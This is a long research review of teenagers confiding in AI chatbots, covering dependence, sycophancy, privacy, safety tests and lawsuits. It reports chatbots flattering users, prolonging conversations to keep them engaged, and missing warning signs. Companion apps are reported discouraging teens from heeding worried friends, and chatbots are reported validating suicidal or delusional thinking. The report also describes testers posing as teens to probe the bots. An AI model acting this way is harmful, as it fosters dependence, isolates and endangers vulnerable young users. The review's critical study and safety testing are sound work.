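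To find out, researchers would need to question the same young people more than once. If those who felt like a burden in September became more dependent by March than others who had started out equally dependent, that would support Lee and Rajesh. If those who were more dependent early on increasingly came to feel like a burden, that would support Liemandt, and both explanations could be true.

### Burden and reciprocity

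Fisher thinks young people are wrong to see burdening others as something to avoid. "When we burden one another, we build reciprocity," she writes. For example, when a girl tells a friend that her parents are separating, the friend gives up an evening to listen. But the friend also learns that the girl trusts her and that she can ask for the same when she needs it. After a few such exchanges, each of them has someone to turn to. In The 74's article, Fisher says this is how people maintain the social contract.

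On this view, a chatbot is a bad substitute for a friend because it asks for nothing in return. When the girl talks to Claude about her parents' separation, she and her friends don't end up owing each other an evening, and her friend has one less reason to think she could ask the girl for help. Fisher also worries about young people who use AI sensibly. She imagines a Brave Face who does very well in a digital literacy course but still loses touch with his acquaintances because he never asks them for help.

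This account of how feeling like a burden could become self-fulfilling depends on other people listening to young people and not using what they hear against them. Many young people can probably rely on that. Alikhan says that more than 80 percent still turn to their parents first for information and support. But some of the young people most drawn to AI have already asked someone for help. According to Vilcarino, 46 percent of those who used AI for their mental health had parents or caregivers who hadn't supported them when they said they needed help.

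Some queer teenagers can risk much more than an awkward evening by confiding in the wrong person. Liem agrees that many of them live in conservative communities, aren't out, and have no one safe to ask. He describes parents who go quiet when their child comes out and religious communities that threaten them. Groos grew up in a small town outside Des Moines, and at 12 she typed questions about her sexuality into a search bar late at night because she would never have asked them aloud. Telling a girl like her that burdening people builds reciprocity would be poor advice if they might reject her for confiding in them.

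Fisher partly anticipates this. She writes that communities have to support young people, and that the pressing question is who they have to turn to. But the Rithm survey recorded only whether respondents felt like a burden, not whether their friends and parents would have minded. A Private Processor whose friends would gladly listen could give the same answers as one whose friends would mock her. Fisher's advice would help the first and might hurt the second.

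A chatbot can also be a step toward confiding in someone. One of Liem's participants talked to ChatGPT about where they might fit on the aromantic and asexual spectrum, and liked that it asked questions they wouldn't have thought of. The participant then discussed the possible labels with their partner and tried them out with friends over time. Liem thinks AI couldn't have done the second part, because the partner and friends knew the participant's history and could see them change.

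## How practical use turns into emotional reliance

Rajesh, the Cornell student who consulted on the Rithm report, thinks young people rarely decide to rely on AI for comfort. "By the time you notice it, the habit is already there," he says in KRDO's copy of The 74's article. He describes a gradual change that begins when a student asks a chatbot for help with an essay or an exam and gets good help. Next the student has it draft an email or a reply to a text, then asks it how to handle an awkward social situation, and before long is using it to process a breakup.

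Rajesh's own reliance on AI also grew before he noticed, but it was for schoolwork. He started by studying with Claude, then had it make personalized study guides, and eventually wondered whether going to class mattered. His experience shows that practical use can grow without becoming emotional.

Lee describes a more sudden beginning in the same article. The young people she heard from remembered turning to AI in one moment of need, such as after a fight with a best friend. The two accounts can fit together, since someone who already does homework with ChatGPT will probably think of it after a fight. But in Rajesh's account, the habit of asking for help slowly spreads to new subjects, while in Lee's, a student could use ChatGPT for chemistry for years and never confide in it until something goes wrong.

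### Evidence for the drift

The Rithm survey can't show whether practical use turns into emotional reliance, because the researchers questioned each person once. The 39 percent who use AI for practical tasks and the 18 percent who use it for emotional support could be at different stages of one process, or they could be different kinds of people. To detect a shift from practical to emotional use, researchers need to question the same people again or read their chats in chronological order. To show that the chatbot causes the shift, they also need to randomly assign people to different chatbots or kinds of conversation.

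Some people describe their own use as Rajesh would expect. Most participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, had first used them for work, school or planning. They moved on to relationship advice and venting so gradually that many didn't notice. One person interviewed for *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) created an AI character to help with a new healthcare job, and their daily talks drifted away from work. But others in that study came to need AI less once a difficult period had passed. Interviews like these also leave out most of the students who asked for homework help and never turned to AI for emotional support.

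*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used chat records, which avoid the problem of faulty memory, to track the roles ChatGPT played in people's conversations over time. ChatGPT mostly gave advice or helped with tasks. The companion role was always the least common, but it grew notably.

In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) came closer to testing whether practical use turns emotional. In August 2024, 114 American adults answered questions about why they used AI. A year later, the same people reported what they used it for and whether their use had become hard to control. Those with stronger practical motives in 2024 reported somewhat more problematic use in 2025. That link nearly disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much people used AI to manage their feelings or overcome difficulties. We would expect this result if practical users develop problems mainly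 when their use turns emotional.

The result is weaker than it sounds, though. Suh and colleagues measured emotional use only in 2025, when they also measured problematic use, so they can't say which came first. The two measures also overlap, since the scale for problematic use covers turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety. Few participants had much of a problem, with only seven of the 114 scoring above the midpoint of that scale.

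Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Among the 331 who still used chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217, or from 52 to 66 percent. Those who had used Character.AI most intensively at the start used it more for companionship a year later, even after the researchers accounted for their initial use for companionship. But 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots.

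Many Character.AI users seem to have found companionship without looking for it. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), only 11.8 percent of users named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51 percent used words such as "friend" or "companion" to describe the relationship. However, Character.AI is an app for talking to characters, so its users poorly represent students who open Gemini to check an equation.

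All of this evidence on change over a year comes from adults. The closest source for teenagers is *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched posts from Reddit's Character.AI forum for words such as "addict" and "attach", then used a language model followed by a manual check to identify 318 posts whose writers said they were 13 to 17.

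These teenagers mostly don't fit the account in which practical use drifts into emotional reliance. Of the posts that gave a reason for using Character.AI, 39 mentioned coping with distress, 24 loneliness and 13 mental health support, while only 10 mentioned creativity and 8 entertainment. Only 13 posts described use that had started out innocently and grown into something serious. Emotional need seems to have come first for many of them, as in Lee's account. The search terms picked out young people already worried about their use, so the posts can't show how common any of this is.

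Some adults drift from practical to emotional use, but nobody has yet measured what share of students who start with homework help do the same.

### Features that could drive it

According to The 74, the Rithm researchers note that even chatbots meant for productivity are engineered to respond with warmth and reassurance, so homework help can turn into a substitute for human contact. Warmth is the best-tested of several features that could have this effect.

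For *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), 284 American children aged 11 to 15 and their parents read two short chats in which a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. In one, the chatbot has a warm, "relational" style and says that it cares and is always there to listen. In the other, it is kind but "transparent" and reminds the student that AI doesn't experience feelings. The children rated both chatbots from 1 to 5.

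| Children's rating | Relational style | Transparent style |
|---|---|---|
| Likable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

About 67 percent of the children preferred the relational chatbot and 14 percent the transparent one, while the rest liked both equally. These figures leave out 31 children who wanted to talk to neither or weren't sure. Among parents, 53 percent preferred the relational chatbot and 29 percent the transparent one. Children who preferred the relational style had poorer family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one.

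Kim and colleagues conclude that the children found both styles similarly helpful, because the difference wasn't statistically significant. I would be cautious, since the gap in helpfulness was larger than the gap in trust, which was significant. More importantly, the children read someone else's conversation once, so the experiment shows that warmth appeals to them but not that it would bring them back every night.

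Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested warmth over time, in adults. They assigned 2,028 people in the UK to talk to a version of the Llama language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it works, and the team found a direction in those numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. They then adjusted the model's internal state, h, to

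h + λv,

where v is that direction and λ sets the strength. At λ = −1 the chatbot was cold and formal, and at λ = +1 it was at its most friendly and personal.

At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people who talked to the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. About 23 percent of all participants showed that pattern, and warmth raised the share by roughly four percentage points.

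Attachment peaked when the chatbot was moderately warm, around λ = 0.5, and fell when it became gushing. The team estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.3, not far below the peak. The rise in sadness came mainly in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose access, so some of it may have been an ordinary reaction to something ending.

Chatbots also tend to agree with people and validate what they say, even when a candid friend would object. Robb and Mann treat this tendency, called sycophancy, as a deliberate way to make companions engaging. But it can also arise unintentionally when developers train chatbots on human ratings.

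In the usual method, people compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model to give each reply a score, r, that predicts these choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If raters choose the more agreeable reply 55 percent of the time, the formula gives that reply a score about 0.2 higher. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty of strength β for moving too far from its original behavior. In the ideal case, this training multiplies the odds of an agreeable reply by e^(0.2 ÷ β). If β is 0.1, the odds rise about sevenfold, so a chatbot that agreed half the time before training would agree about 88 percent of the time afterward. As this hypothetical example shows, a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the chatbot.

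Kirk and colleagues point out that these ratings usually come from single exchanges, when a warm chatbot seems most appealing. Their participants' enthusiasm faded within weeks, so developers who rely on first impressions will overestimate how much people want warmth in the long run.

Agreement could lead users from schoolwork to personal matters. For example, a girl who asks whether her text to a friend sounds fair, and is told that it does, has a reason to ask about the next one. Neither Kim's team nor Kirk's varied agreement separately from warmth, so how much agreement contributes on its own is still a guess.

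Memory of past conversations is another plausible cause. A student who has been telling ChatGPT about her roommate since September doesn't have to explain the situation again, as she would with a new friend or a counselor. Kirk and colleagues tested this by giving some chatbots access to earlier chats. People noticed the difference, rating the chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100 with access and 33 without. But access made no difference to how much they liked the chatbot, and made them only slightly more likely to see it as a friend. Warm chatbots without memory also seemed more personalized than cold ones. The evidence that memory causes emotional reliance is weak so far, though four weeks may be too short for it to have much effect.

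The evidence that constant availability encourages reliance comes more from users' accounts than from experiments. In Robb and Mann's survey, 17 percent of teens who used AI companions gave it as a reason for using them. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), an analysis of Reddit discussions relevant to teens, describes AI companions as an always-available first place to confide or look for support. A boy who has to wait until morning to call a friend may find the problem less pressing by then, or he may make the call, but a chatbot can give him relief at once.

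That relief seems to be real, at least briefly. In the week-long study *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants felt less lonely after each daily session. Loneliness also fell over the week in the comparison group, so it's unclear whether the benefit built up. Quick, short-lived relief could easily bring people back for more, but researchers in most of these trials told people to chat every day, so it's hard to tell what round-the-clock access adds.

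Finally, chatbots often end a reply with a question or an offer. They might offer another practice problem after an algebra question, or invite the user to say more after a sad message. The relational chatbot in Kim's experiment ends its first reply with "Want to talk about it?" Zhang and colleagues include attempts to prolong engagement among the behaviors that can seem responsive without being good for the user. The chatbot in Kim's experiment also expressed warmth and promised support, so we can't tell how much the invitation to talk contributed to the children's preference.

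### What the month-long trials found

The largest trial of ordinary ChatGPT use is by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 adults, with an average age of about 40, talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice. They also assigned the topic, which was personal, non-personal or the participant's choice. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), confirms that the researchers planned the comparison of topics in advance.

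People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. This is the trial's best-known result, but it is a correlation. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so someone having a bad month might have talked more because of it. On average, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

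More surprisingly, subjects randomly assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly less emotionally dependent than those assigned to open-ended ones. Among people who talked for longer, non-personal conversation, about subjects such as how history shaped technology, was associated with greater dependence. If that holds up, people can become attached to a chatbot without confiding in it. Rajesh would then be right that practical use can lead to dependence, but wrong that people must first discuss social problems and breakups with the chatbot.

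Kirk and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their trial, people who discussed emotional subjects relied on the chatbot more than those who discussed politics, and the gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. But the two teams measured different things. Kirk's team counted wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions as part of reliance, which is naturally more common among people who discuss problems during them. Fang's team asked about needing the chatbot and feeling distress without it. The comparison groups also differed. Fang's could talk about anything they liked, which is probably more enjoyable than the policy debates in Kirk's trial.

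At average levels of use, people in both voice groups were less dependent than those who typed, so a human-sounding voice didn't increase dependence either. Voice users may have been less dependent because they disclosed less, perhaps out of concern that someone else might overhear.

Two smaller trials found little sign of dependence. Suh and colleagues drew their participants from a five-week experiment in which 89 of 149 people used a chatbot daily for emotional and social purposes. Those 89 became more attached to it but did not report becoming more dependent. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming.

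Novelty can also wear off. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes earlier research in which people found a chatbot less appealing over time and told it less about themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports mixed findings, with some studies linking heavy companion use to dependence and others finding no measurable effect.

On balance, these trials suggest that using a chatbot for a few minutes a day for a month doesn't make most adults dependent, though a warm chatbot raises the risk somewhat. They are much weaker evidence about a 15-year-old who talks to one for two hours a night, and researchers can't ethically assign a teenager to do that.

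### Replacing people or practicing for them

Michelle Culver, the Rithm Project's founder, worries that young people who come to rely on AI will "offload the relational work to AI" and be unprepared for the friction of real relationships. She compares this to students skipping the struggle of learning academic material. The more hopeful view is that young people can rehearse with a chatbot and then do better with people.

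Culver worries that AI takes up time people would have spent with each other, which researchers call displacement, and that young people lose social skills or never develop them.

Zhang and colleagues have the most direct evidence about time spent with people. Adults who used Character.AI more intensively at the follow-up spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. The effect through this route was very small, since a large difference in intensity, of one standard deviation, corresponded to a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations in well-being (0.17 × 0.14). The researchers asked about in-person time only in the second survey, so they can't show that it had fallen. People with fewer friends nearby may instead have had more time for Character.AI.

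In 24 of the Reddit posts, teenagers described losing or neglecting relationships. One had stopped answering the friend who introduced them to the app, and regretted it. But 18 posts described using the app less after the writer made friends, started a relationship or became busy with other things, which suggests the app had been making up for something missing in their lives.

Randomized evidence so far doesn't support the idea that chatbots displace time with other people. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm chatbot, rather than a cold one, had no detectable effect on loneliness or social connection. But participants used the chatbot for only ten minutes each weekday, which leaves plenty of time for friends. One of the teenagers on Reddit reported 89 hours of screen time in a week, which must take time from other activities.

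Robb and Mann report that 39 percent of teen companion users have transferred social skills from AI to real life, which is the best-known figure in favor of rehearsal. Users saw a list of skills and marked any they had practiced with a companion and then used in real life. The most common answers were starting conversations (18 percent), giving advice (14 percent) and expressing emotions (13 percent). The 39 percent is a share of the 758 companion users, so it is about 28 percent of all the teens surveyed.

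Another 60 percent said they didn't use AI companions to practice social skills. The list had no option for having practiced without benefit, so this group and the 39 percent make up nearly everyone. Many teens say they practice, then, but the figure doesn't measure how often practice works. A girl who already knew how to start a conversation could truthfully have ticked the box. Fewer than one in ten users gave practicing social skills as a reason for using companions, though they could choose up to three reasons.

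Some children who might need social practice are getting it from AI. In Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey, 40 percent of AI users aged 9 to 17 had used AI to practice conversations or social skills. The share was 47 percent among those who found it harder to make friends and 37 percent among those who didn't find it hard at all. But children who struggle socially were also more likely to discuss their feelings with AI, which could become a substitute for making friends.

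The chatbot's suggestions probably matter too. Both chats in Kim's experiment end with the student planning to speak to the group the next day, so a warm chatbot can still encourage someone to talk to other people. In their trial, Fang and colleagues found that ChatGPT in text mode suggested a social activity in about 15 percent of messages, though this figure doesn't show whether participants followed the suggestions.

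Researchers could test rehearsal fairly simply by asking teenagers who are dreading a difficult conversation to prepare for it with a chatbot, with a friend or alone, then finding out who went through with it and how it went. They would need to repeat this over months to learn whether the skill lasts or the teenager just gets better at asking ChatGPT. Nobody has shown that AI damages or improves young people's social skills. Until someone runs such a test, I think displacement is a reasonable concern for heavy users of companion apps, and a much weaker one for a student who occasionally asks for help with a text.

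### Long-term effects

The Rithm Project's own list of ten open questions about how AI will affect relationships reflects this. Amy Blankson wrote it after interviews with 37 experts. According to the project's summary, one question is under what conditions AI strengthens, mediates or displaces human connection. Another is how it affects skills such as regulating emotions, seeing another person's perspective and asking for help. Culver fears young people will lose these skills, and the trials above didn't test them directly.

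The experts also want to know whether emotional support from AI has similar results to support from a person. Fang's team compared different ways of using ChatGPT, and Kirk's compared warmer and colder chatbots. Neither compared a chatbot with a friend who listens, the comparison most important to a teenager deciding whom to confide in.

The experts also ask how using AI affects a young person's sense of identity and trust in their own judgment, and how soon anyone could detect a change. These effects may take years to appear. The year-long studies by Suh and Zhang included only adults, whose habits with other people were largely formed before chatbots existed. A 13-year-old who takes every quarrel to an AI may be learning how to handle quarrels for the first time. To study the effects, researchers would have to follow children from about that age into their twenties. The experts expect AI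 companions to become more personalized and to move into wearable devices and robots during that time, so a study that began today might produce results about products that are no longer in use.

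## Whether confiding in AI is in fact less risky

Teenagers often have good reason not to tell a friend something, because the friend may blame them. *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), from the child-protection nonprofit Thorn, found that 35 percent of American children aged 9 to 17 put all or most of the blame for a leaked nude photo on the person in it. In 2019, the figure was 49 percent.

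A chatbot is unlikely to blame her, and it can't tell the rest of her class. But the company behind it may keep what she writes, the reply may be bad, and the people who could get the picture removed may never hear about it. These risks are harder to see than a friend's reaction, and researchers know much more about some of them than about others.

### Where the message goes

Deleting a ChatGPT chat doesn't always erase it. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, but from May to September 2025, a federal court made the company keep them because they might be evidence in The New York Times' copyright suit against it. The order covered users who had nothing to do with the dispute.

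OpenAI's staff may also read some chats. The company announced in August 2025 that when its software detects a user planning to hurt someone else, trained reviewers look at the conversation and may alert the police if they judge the threat imminent. It was not reporting self-harm to the police at the time, to respect users' privacy.

What a teenager tells a chatbot is more likely to reach a parent than the police. Dataconomy reports that an OpenAI spokesperson, replying to critics of ChatGPT, listed "parental notifications for acute distress" among its safeguards. A boy who confides in ChatGPT to keep his desperation from his parents could end up alerting them. In an emergency, that may save his life. It could also put a queer teenager in a difficult position at home, since the parents will want to know what is wrong.

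Companies also differ in how they treat minors. According to Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI all had teen accounts in the fall of 2025, and parents could supervise or control those on ChatGPT and Gemini. Claude had no protections specific to teenagers, because Anthropic's terms allow only adults to use it.

These protections do little for a teenager who gives a false birthday. In the Thorn survey, 47 percent of children had used an app, website or platform before they were old enough, and 63 percent of those, or about 30 percent of all the children surveyed, had lied about their age to do it. The question covered platforms of every kind, so the share who have lied to a chatbot company is probably lower.

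Companion apps raise a different privacy problem, because people are supposed to tell them personal things. Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions* reports that 24 percent of teens who use AI companions have shared private information such as their real name, location or secrets. That is about 17 percent of all teens. The apps' terms often give the companies permanent rights to this material, including the right to alter it and make money from it.

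Several plaintiffs argue that OpenAI had no right to children's data. On 13 October 2026, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over how the company acquired it. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the next day, also accusing it of using children's data without proper consent. The courts have yet to decide these accusations.

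A classmate who repeats a secret may cause harm the same day. A secret stored on a company's server may never hurt anyone, but the person who typed it can't know who will have access to it in ten years. A text to a friend also leaves a record, and the friend can take a screenshot. So confiding in a chatbot is less private than talking in person, but not clearly less private than a group chat.

### How good the replies are

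Common Sense Media produced its 2025 assessment with psychiatrists at Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab. Testers posed as teenagers in distress and sent thousands of queries to ChatGPT (running GPT-5), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI, according to Dupré in *Fundamentally Unsafe*. The scenarios covered 13 mental health conditions, including anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis.

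The testers described some problems in a single, explicit message. In other conversations, the supposed teenager revealed symptoms gradually, which the psychiatrists considered closer to how teenagers really talk. For each conversation, the team assessed whether the chatbot noticed that the user could be in danger and took reasonable steps to help.

The chatbots often responded appropriately to explicit messages, and their handling of suicidal thoughts had improved significantly. They did much worse in longer conversations, where they missed signs of hallucinations, mania and disordered eating, followed side topics, or offered physical explanations for psychiatric symptoms. They also tended to end with another question when they should have referred the user to a person who could help.

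The testers think this happens partly because chatbots process each message somewhat independently, but that is doubtful, since a chatbot normally receives the earlier messages along with the new one. It more likely gives too little weight to a hint from twenty messages ago.

The team rated the overall risk "unacceptable" and advised teenagers not to use chatbots for emotional support. The test conversations are good evidence that the chatbots missed warning signs, but weaker evidence for such broad advice, because the testers didn't measure what happens to real teenagers and most emotional conversations are about a fight or a bad day, not psychosis. The team also calls mental health support one of the most common ways teens use AI, reasoning that three in four use it for companionship. That figure appears to be the share who had ever tried an AI companion, and far fewer used one for emotional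 support.

Meta said the test predated important safety updates, according to Education Week. OpenAI objected that the assessment ignored safeguards such as crisis hotlines, reminders to take a break and alerts to parents. OpenAI has a point about the alerts, because the testers deliberately excluded parental notification and judged only the chatbots' replies.

In August 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that campaigns against harmful online content, published figures on how often ChatGPT gave harmful responses, which a rating of "unacceptable" does not show. Its researchers invented three 13-year-olds, one asking about self-harm and suicide, one about eating disorders and one about drugs. Vilcarino (2025), in *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis*, reports that each had 20 prepared prompts. Altiorem's *Fake friend* reports that 638 of 1,200 responses (53 percent) were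 harmful. The rate was highest for eating disorders, at 66 percent. Nearly half of the harmful responses included a personalized suggestion for continuing the conversation.

The 53 percent figure is less precise than it looks. Three characters with 20 prompts each make only 60 different prompts, so the researchers must have collected about 20 responses to each. The usual margin of error for 1,200 independent responses is 2.8 points, but if ChatGPT answers the same prompt in much the same way every time, the margin is closer to 13 points, as it would be for a sample of 60. The researchers also collected the responses through the API, which software developers use, and a teenager using the app might get different ones. Most importantly, they chose prompts on dangerous subjects, so the figure doesn't measure how often teenagers' own conversations go wrong.

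Companion apps seem to be worse than general-purpose chatbots. In an earlier assessment by Common Sense Media and the Stanford psychiatrists, researchers posed as teenagers on Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. One told her companion that she was hearing voices and thinking of going out into the woods, and it replied that a trip for the two of them sounded like fun, according to Stanford University's *Why AI companions and young people can make for a dangerous mix*. When testers said that real friends were worried about how much they used the app, companions discouraged them from listening. This is particularly serious because it can turn a teenager away from the people who have noticed a problem.

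Another research team posed as teenagers dealing with suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or drug use, using case studies from medical education. It also found that companions handled crises even worse than general assistants, according to Scimex's *Popular chatbots aren't ready to support teens in crisis*.

Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), published in May, covers more than 3,100 exchanges between researchers and five apps sold specifically for mental health. The apps were often no safer than general-purpose chatbots, and the researchers rated one of the most popular "unacceptable". But they also identified what a safer design looks like, so the failures aren't inevitable.

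Chatbots have improved most clearly in handling suicide and self-harm. Northeastern University reports that two researchers who had once found very few safeguards on these subjects tested newer models and found that most held up, though they did much worse on other sensitive topics. The remaining weakness, then, is in problems that users only hint at or that companies haven't prioritized. The general-purpose chatbots in the 2025 tests are now over a year old, and their ratings shouldn't be applied to current models without retesting.

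None of these researchers gave the same test to people. A 15-year-old friend would probably miss early signs of psychosis too, and might give terrible advice about dieting. But a friend, however unskilled, will see the person at school the next day and can tell an adult if he looks worse.

### Deaths and lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in Southern California, died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to their lawsuit, he first used ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it, and it validated his most self-destructive thoughts. Stanford University's article also describes a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after forming an intense bond with an AI companion. His mother alleges in her lawsuit that the chatbot initiated abusive and sexual interactions with him.

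By November 2025, researchers knew of at least four teenagers and two young adults whose deaths had some link to conversations with AI about mental health, according to slides from Common Sense Media and Stanford Brainstorm Lab (2025). The number of lawsuits has grown since. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. The plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous because it reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The cases, now before a San Francisco court, concern GPT-4o, an older model, according to Tech Justice Law's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*, an account from the plaintiffs' side.

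Most of these cases are about adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a court motion that discusses eight of them. Five of the eight are over the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48.

Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four more suits in October 2026. One is over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who was the peacemaker among his friends. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (the ancient Greek idea of a good life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. He believes the chatbot convinced Mathias that someone with his character was bound to suffer. When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on 1 December, it was still unclear whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

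State governments are suing as well. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and a federal judge has since returned the case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Eight more states sued in October, so nine state courts are due to consider similar claims. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of advertising its products as safe when they were harmful. They also cite the chatbots' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company set out to make users dependent.

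The lawsuits can establish what happened to particular people, but not how often chatbots cause harm. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know how many distressed young people confide in chatbots, how many of them die, and how many would have died even without using one. A count of lawsuits provides none of these figures. It includes only deaths where the family found the chats, suspected a connection and was able to sue.

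The RAND survey implies that about 8.3 million young Americans had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide in a given year even if chatbots had no effect. That would be about 830 deaths, and many of those young people would leave behind chats about how they felt. If chatbots raised or lowered the risk by a tenth, there would be 83 more or 83 fewer deaths, but prevented deaths don't lead to lawsuits. A dozen or even a hundred lawsuits would be compatible with chatbots raising the risk, lowering it or having no effect.

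But transcripts from the cases are valuable because they show how a chatbot replied to a real teenager. Testers who pose as teenagers for an afternoon can't reproduce months of conversation.

### Secrets that go no further

A boy whose stepfather hits him can tell a chatbot about it, but the chatbot can't visit the house or keep him safe. If he feels better afterward and tells nobody else, the violence will probably continue. In the RAND survey, most young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told no one. Telling no one hardly matters for a passing worry, but it can matter a great deal when someone else is causing the harm.

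The Thorn survey, which questioned 1,003 children aged 9 to 17 in November and December 2025, has the best data on this. Thirty percent had asked a chatbot or AI companion for help after something scary or confusing happened. Twenty-one percent had asked about something that happened to them and 20 percent about something that happened to someone else, so about 11 percent had asked about both. The question could cover anything from abuse to a confusing text, so the 30 percent figure doesn't measure serious harm.

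Thorn also asked about a narrower group, the 27 percent of children who had experienced an online sexual interaction, which includes receiving sexual messages or nude photos, or someone asking for a nude photo or pressing them to appear on camera. Of these children, 15 percent told a chatbot or asked it for guidance, compared with 7 percent of those who had been bullied or made uncomfortable online. The 15 percent were around 40 children, or about 4 percent of all those surveyed.

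Thorn's *Young people are turning to AI after online harm* (2026) asks what happens when a chatbot is "the first — or only — place" a child reveals sexual harm. These situations are very different, because a child who tells a chatbot first may tell her mother the next day. Thorn's summaries don't give the number who told only a chatbot, but they do report that 46 percent of the children with these experiences told a friend or a trusted adult and 15 percent went to AI. All or none of the children who went to AI could also have told a friend or a trusted adult, so the share who told a chatbot but neither of these is between 0 and 15 percent.

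Another 20 percent said they had turned to no one for support. In 2025 the list of answers included AI chatbots, so these children probably hadn't confided in one either. About 45 percent of them said they were embarrassed and worried about being judged, and 32 percent feared trouble with their family. These percentages come from only about 54 children. A child who would otherwise say nothing could be better off with a chatbot that explains how to block and report someone and encourages her to tell an adult.

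It's also unclear whether chatbots are drawing children away from people. Thorn found that teenagers had become more likely since 2020 to seek help offline after an online sexual interaction, even though chatbots arrived during those years. Children aged 9 to 12 had become less likely to seek it, but fewer of them use chatbots (60 percent, compared with 73 percent of teenagers). If AI were the main reason children stopped telling people, we would expect the opposite pattern. But many other things changed after 2020, and this part of the survey included few children aged 9 to 12.

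In Thorn's *As AI becomes part of kids’ response to online harm* (2026), research director Amanda Goharian asks whether these tools are designed to help young people turn to trusted adults. For a child in danger, that probably matters more than whether the chatbot sounds kind.

### Who feels better

*Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* (Moore, Kelly and Dvir, 2026) describes a hypothetical girl who lies awake at 2 a.m. worrying about a friend. She tells a chatbot that she is stressed, and 20 minutes later she is calm enough to sleep. The three clinicians say this pattern is very common. It fits the week-long study of AI companions in which people felt less lonely after each session.

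There is much less evidence that general-purpose chatbots help teenagers over a longer period. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who worked on the safety tests, acknowledges anecdotal reports that AI companions have eased loneliness, depression and anxiety and improved communication skills. She wants more studies before deciding whether the apps are appropriate for children.

Researchers have tested some purpose-built mental health chatbots more rigorously. In a 2017 trial, 70 people aged 18 to 28 either used Woebot, a chatbot that teaches techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy, or read an online guide to depression. After two weeks, depression had fallen more among the Woebot users. Woebot's developers wrote its replies in advance, whereas ChatGPT generates new ones.

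In 2025, a Dartmouth team published a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that generates its own replies. The trial included 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at risk of an eating disorder. Those who used Therabot for four weeks improved more than those on a waiting list. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by about half on average.

These results are encouraging, but they can't be assumed to hold for a 14-year-old using ChatGPT. The participants were adults, and the Dartmouth researchers monitored the conversations in case someone was in danger. A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat, because the people on it know they are getting no treatment. Moore and colleagues point out that only a few purpose-built chatbots have been tested in controlled studies, while most teenagers use general-purpose ones. The May 2026 tests also showed that an app marketed as a mental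 health tool is not necessarily safer than ChatGPT.

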